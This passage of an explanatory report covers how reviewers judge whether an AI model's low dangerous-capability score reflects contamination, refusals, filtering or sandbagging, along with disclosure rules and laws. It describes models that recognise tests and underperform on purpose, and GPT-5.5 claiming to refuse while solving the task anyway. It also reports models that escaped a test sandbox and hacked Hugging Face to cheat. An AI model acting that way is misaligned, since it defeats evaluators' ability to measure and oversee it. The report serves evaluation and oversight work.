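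With six independent tests like this one, the average residual has a standard deviation of 0.2/√6 = 0.082. The predictions are then 3.2 standard deviations apart, and the reviewer would be wrong only about 5% of the time. But the residuals may be correlated. If the correlation between each pair is 0.2, six tests give only as much information as three independent ones, and the separation falls to 2.3 standard deviations. Tests from different subjects and in different formats are therefore better than six quizzes by the same team.

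Suppose Model X averages 64% on the six tests, a logit of 0.575. That is 2.5 standard errors below the prediction from its reported scores and 0.7 above the prediction from its corrected scores, so the harmless tests support the correction. They also give a second estimate of the inflation. Dividing the 0.208 shortfall from the reported-score prediction by the slope of 0.8 gives 0.26, with a standard error of 0.10, compared with 0.329 from the audit. Using 0.26 would move the corrected hazard residual from −1.0 to −1.2 standard deviations, which is still ordinary.

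As with a fresh counterpart, the shortfall measures how much more inflated Model X's scores are than those of its references. This method requires running the private tests on all 20 models, but not searching their training data.

Evaluators already have some of the tests they need for this. In April 2026, SecureBio tested two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on several biology benchmarks. One, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, covers methods that any molecular biology lab needs. Another, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, covers work on pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse, such as poxviruses. The two are well matched because SecureBio modelled both on its Virology Capabilities Test. The later version of GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% on the molecular biology test and 64.7% on the pathogen test, and beat every human expert who took either one. It had no shortfall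 to explain, but a reviewer could use the same pair on a model that did. If a model scores as predicted on ordinary lab methods but far lower than predicted on dangerous pathogens, its problem is specific to hazardous topics.

Refusals alone may explain that problem. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the pathogen test. If a model would get 65% of the questions right but refuses a random 35% of them, it scores about 42% when graders count refusals as wrong. That lowers the logit by 0.93, or 3.7 standard deviations given Model X's scatter, which is far more than the effect of the two leaked benchmarks.

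SecureBio also calculates scores on only the questions a model answers. These scores can be too high if the model refuses the harder questions. Claude Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on both tests by this measure, but it refused more than half of the molecular biology test and over 90% of the pathogen test. The molecular biology refusals show that a harmless test can also draw refusals if it is too close to the hazardous subject, so the reviewer should get the refusal rate for both tests.

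Even counting refusals takes some care. In SecureBio's tests of protein design, GPT-5.5 often said it couldn't help and then offered an "alternative" that partly or fully solved the original task. In one task, it said this in every run and still earned marks.

### What the comparison can't settle

A developer may filter hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Filtering lowers the hazard scores and leaves most harmless scores on trend, just as suppression does. But a filtered model's low score is accurate, and the developer has arguably done something good. The reviewer should ask what the filter removed and when, and check whether the model is weak on those same topics.

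Fine-tuning a model briefly on some hazard questions may also help show whether it is hiding knowledge or never learned it. A model that is hiding knowledge may then answer other hazard questions well, while one that never learned the material should improve much less. The reviewer could also give the model relevant papers or a search tool. If its score then recovers, the filter offers little protection against a user who can find the same papers.

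The comparison fails if a model recognises tests and underperforms on harmless and hazardous ones alike. If it holds back on the general benchmarks too, its index falls and so does the predicted hazard score. With a slope of 0.9, for example, lowering every general logit by 0.5 and the hazard logit by 0.45 leaves the residual unchanged. If it holds back only on an outside evaluator's private tests, it will fall short on both kinds, and the reviewer will probably conclude that its public scores are inflated.

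Evaluators can make this harder by mixing harmless and hazardous items and by making the tasks look like ordinary work, but a capable model may still recognise them. A developer that knew what the harmless tests were for could arrange the same pattern on purpose, but its advertised scores would then look inflated.

Harmless tests, like fresh counterparts, miss some of the inflation from training on the test task. The shortfall on the harmless tests will then be too small, and a reviewer could mistake an honest hazard score for a suppressed one.

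The gap can have several causes at once. Suppose Model X's developer had reported a hazard score of 40% instead of 47%. The uncorrected residual would be −0.849, or −3.4 standard deviations. Correcting for the measured inflation raises it to −0.553, or −2.1 standard deviations after allowing for the uncertainty in the correction. Contamination therefore accounts for about a third of the gap. If the developer's only defence is that two benchmarks leaked, the claim is true but leaves most of the gap unexplained.

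### What to do next

The reviewer's next step depends on what the audit found and on whether the corrected residual is ordinary or still beyond the limit. A strong finding means the audit confirmed exposure and somebody measured the inflation, with some check on the reference models. A weak finding means the audit found signs of exposure but nobody measured its effect, so the reviewer subtracts only the capped allowance. "None" means an audit with good power found nothing.

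| Audit finding | Corrected residual is ordinary | Corrected residual is still low |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Lift the flag and publish both residuals. Check elicitation separately. | Keep the flag for the rest of the gap. Run harmless private tests and ask for transcripts of the hazard tests. |
| Weak | If the allowance made the difference, suspend the flag and set a date for measuring the inflation. Restore the flag if no measurement arrives. | Keep the flag. Ask for scores on a fresh counterpart, and subtract no more than the cap until they arrive. |
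| None | There is no correction to make and no flag to lift. Record the audit's power with the result. | Set contamination aside. Investigate refusals, elicitation, filtering and sandbagging. |
| Not done | Don't raise a flag, but treat the result as provisional. Inflated reference models could be hiding a shortfall. | Keep the flag and ask for an audit. Run harmless private tests in the meantime, since they don't require access to training data. |

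Model X's audit alone doesn't quite qualify it for the top row, because nobody tested 12 of its 20 reference models. The six harmless tests provide the missing evidence, so the reviewer can remove the flag.

Contamination justifies removing a flag only if the measured amount explains enough of the gap to bring the score back within the limit. The reverse calculation gives the amount of contamination needed, which was small for Model X.

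Lifting the flag also doesn't show that the developer tested the model well. Suppose better prompts and tools would have raised Model X's hazard score from 47% to 56%. Its corrected residual would then have risen from −1.1 standard deviations to +0.4, ignoring the uncertainty in the correction. Both residuals are ordinary, so the line can't show which score is closer to what the model can do, and the reported score may be 9 points too low.

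Elicitation therefore needs its own review. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers who sign it to be at least as good at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers report about their methods with that requirement. A reviewer could start with that comparison, whatever the contamination audit found.

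### Contamination as an excuse

Developers gain from high general scores because customers and investors compare them. If a hazard score later looks too low, a developer can tell the reviewer that its general scores were inflated, even though it already benefited from them at launch. A developer that carefully removes benchmarks from its training data gives up this defence, so a reviewer who readily accepts it would reward carelessness.

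Much of the advantage disappears if a developer that wants a correction in the safety review also has to publish the corrected general scores everywhere else. Model X's developer would have to advertise 75% and 82% on the two leaked benchmarks instead of 85% and 90%. Those are the right numbers if the leaks are real, so a developer that is unwilling to make the change gives the reviewer a reason to doubt its claim.

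There is also a strong case for fixing the audit and correction rules before anyone knows the hazard score. Otherwise the developer can keep testing until it gets a positive result. Suppose it waits until its model is flagged and then runs three membership tests on each of four benchmarks. If each test has a 5% false positive rate and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one positive result is 46% even if nothing leaked. The developer can also audit only the benchmarks on which its model did best, and not audit the reference models at all.

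The rules should specify the general benchmarks, the reference models, the audit methods, how to measure inflation, the cap on undocumented allowances and the threshold for a flag. The developer usually runs the hazard tests itself, and signatories to the European Commission's Code are expected to run lighter evaluations throughout development, so a developer will have a good idea of the hazard score long before launch. Rules written for one model would therefore have to be in place before those early tests. A standing set of rules for all models avoids this timing problem.

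A reviewer who ignored everything discovered after the hazard score would leave some honest developers with flags they didn't deserve, because people often find leaks late. Auditors found serious problems in SWE-bench Pro, for example, only after OpenAI had recommended it.

The reviewer can still accept new evidence after fixing the rules. A leak found a year later can count if it meets the standard of proof set in advance and someone has looked for the same leak in the reference models. The reviewer should then recalculate every past review that used the benchmark, including the ones that raised no flag. Some flags will disappear, but if the leak turns out to be mostly in the reference models, some models that passed will now be flagged. A developer that reports a late leak can't know how the recalculation will affect its other models, which makes a late leak less attractive as an excuse.

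The Code requires Signatories to update a model's safety report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for its safety has been materially undermined, for instance because the risk assessment was materially inaccurate. Late evidence that the reference models' general benchmark scores were inflated could meet that condition, because it makes a low hazard score more suspicious. Evidence that the reviewed model's own general scores were inflated wouldn't trigger an update, because it makes the low hazard score less suspicious, but developers have good reason to volunteer it themselves.

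### What a report should disclose

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that evaluation results should disclose their limitations and that developers should disclose enough about their methods for others to audit them. For residual review, that means:

- **General scores:** every score, with the benchmark's version, the date, the tools and thinking effort, and any tasks the developer left out.
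- **Contamination audit:** the datasets searched, what counted as a match, the audit's power and the finding for each benchmark, with "unknown" where nobody looked.
- **Inflation:** the estimate for each leaked benchmark, its standard error and how the developer obtained it.
- **Filtering:** the kinds of hazardous material removed from the training data, and at which stage.
- **Hazard tests:** the model version, safeguards, elicitation methods, refusal rate and internet access for every configuration tested, including those with results the developer would rather not highlight.
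- **Prediction:** the reference models, the fitted line, the limit for a flag, and the residual before and after correction.
- **Rules and revisions:** the date on which the developer or reviewer fixed the rules, and a log of later changes.

The exact configuration matters even for a general benchmark. *How good is Mythos?* notes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives a SWE-bench Pro score of 77.8% in a table, while its chart on memorisation implies 84.8%. Those scores are 0.47 apart on the logit scale. In a four-benchmark index like Model X's, using one instead of the other would change the residual by 0.4 standard deviations.

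A model with internet access can find answers to hazard tests as well as general ones. Copied answers raise the hazard score and could hide a shortfall. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment. They broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat. The break-in is good evidence of hacking ability, but the resulting score no longer measures what the test was meant to measure.

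Some of this information shouldn't be public. For example, a detailed list of filtered biology papers would help people who want to misuse them. The developer can give sensitive details to the reviewer and publish a summary that states what it withheld.

### What the law requires

The European Commission's Code comes closest to requiring contamination evidence, but only for the tests that developers use to assess serious risks. Its Safety and Security chapter requires these tests to have "internal validity", meaning that their results are accurate and free from methodological flaws. A glossary entry lists example ways to demonstrate this, such as keeping test data out of training, so developers can use other methods instead. The entry mentions canary strings, which are distinctive markers that benchmark authors put in their files so that developers can recognise and exclude them. A general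 benchmark that appears only in a launch announcement isn't covered.

The chapter would still help a reviewer. Signatories must give evaluation teams, including independent external ones, relevant training data and test sets "as appropriate", which could let the teams check whether test questions leaked into the training data. Signatories' reports to the EU's AI Office must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, a description of how they elicited the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The public may get only a summary. The AI Office would therefore have much of what it needs to judge the hazard score, but it might have little evidence about whether contamination inflated the general scores.

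Contamination could also matter in a part of the Code that doesn't mention it. A developer can skip some duties, such as external evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on relevant lightweight benchmarks. Suppose the earlier model's real score was 75% but a leak raised it to 85%. A clean new model that scored 80% would meet this condition despite being more capable. The Code's other conditions and its required safety margin for measurement error could prevent this mistake, but auditing the earlier model for contamination would be the most direct way to do so.

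Developers don't have to follow the Code. They can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement.

California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. The section that sets out these duties doesn't mention contamination, but it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That might cover a developer that made up a claim of contamination to explain a low hazard score. A developer that wrongly blamed contamination, but did so reasonably and in good faith, would be exempt.

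New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Late amendments brought the act closer to California's law (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), which makes a specific duty to report contamination unlikely. New York could still add one, because Pozza, Scott and White also note that a new state office can make rules under the act. The final act leaves out third-party audits (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

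Illinois will require annual audits from 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Its governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. The audit section of the engrossed bill, an earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, doesn't mention contamination. Under that version, the auditor checks compliance with the section, which includes whether the developer has followed its own published safety framework. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, can't have a financial interest in the developer, and can't be paid according to the result.

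The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four commitments, and none mentions contamination. Outside auditors will assess whether each company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. The accord doesn't specify a single testing method or appoint a common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

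The companies have agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. However, Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies could include contamination checks in the standards they are about to write.

Developers could also use the state laws to commit themselves to rules for contamination audits. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published safety framework and to publish any material change to it within 30 days, with a justification. If the framework included the audit rules, the developer would find it hard to change them quietly after a bad hazard score, and from 2028 an Illinois auditor could check whether it had followed them.

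### The nearest published case

The closest published comparison concerns Claude Mythos Preview, whose hazard scores weren't low. *How good is Mythos?* compared the model with the trend in other models' scores. Its higher estimate for general capability put Mythos Preview two months ahead of the trend, largely because of SWE-bench Pro, where the author had concerns about memorisation. The median estimate across several cybersecurity evaluations, including ones run by the UK AI Security Institute and Microsoft, was 0.75 months ahead.

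The lead in cyber capability is therefore about five weeks shorter than the lead in general capability, a gap far too small to interpret. The range for the general estimate ran from 0.3 to 4.5 months, and the cyber estimate could plausibly have been as high as 2.6 months. Contamination of SWE-bench Pro would push the results in this direction by inflating the general estimate, but the author also found that the general lead might come partly from how the analysis dated the model's release.

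There is also no case of contamination explaining a low hazard score in OpenAI's audits of the two coding benchmarks, Anthropic's screening for memorised solutions or SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5. OpenAI and Anthropic found leaks but weren't trying to explain a hazard score, and SecureBio found high hazard scores. The argument for correcting the prediction therefore rests on the arithmetic and on experiments with leaked general benchmarks. A developer that blames contamination for a low hazard score has to supply the measurements for its own model.
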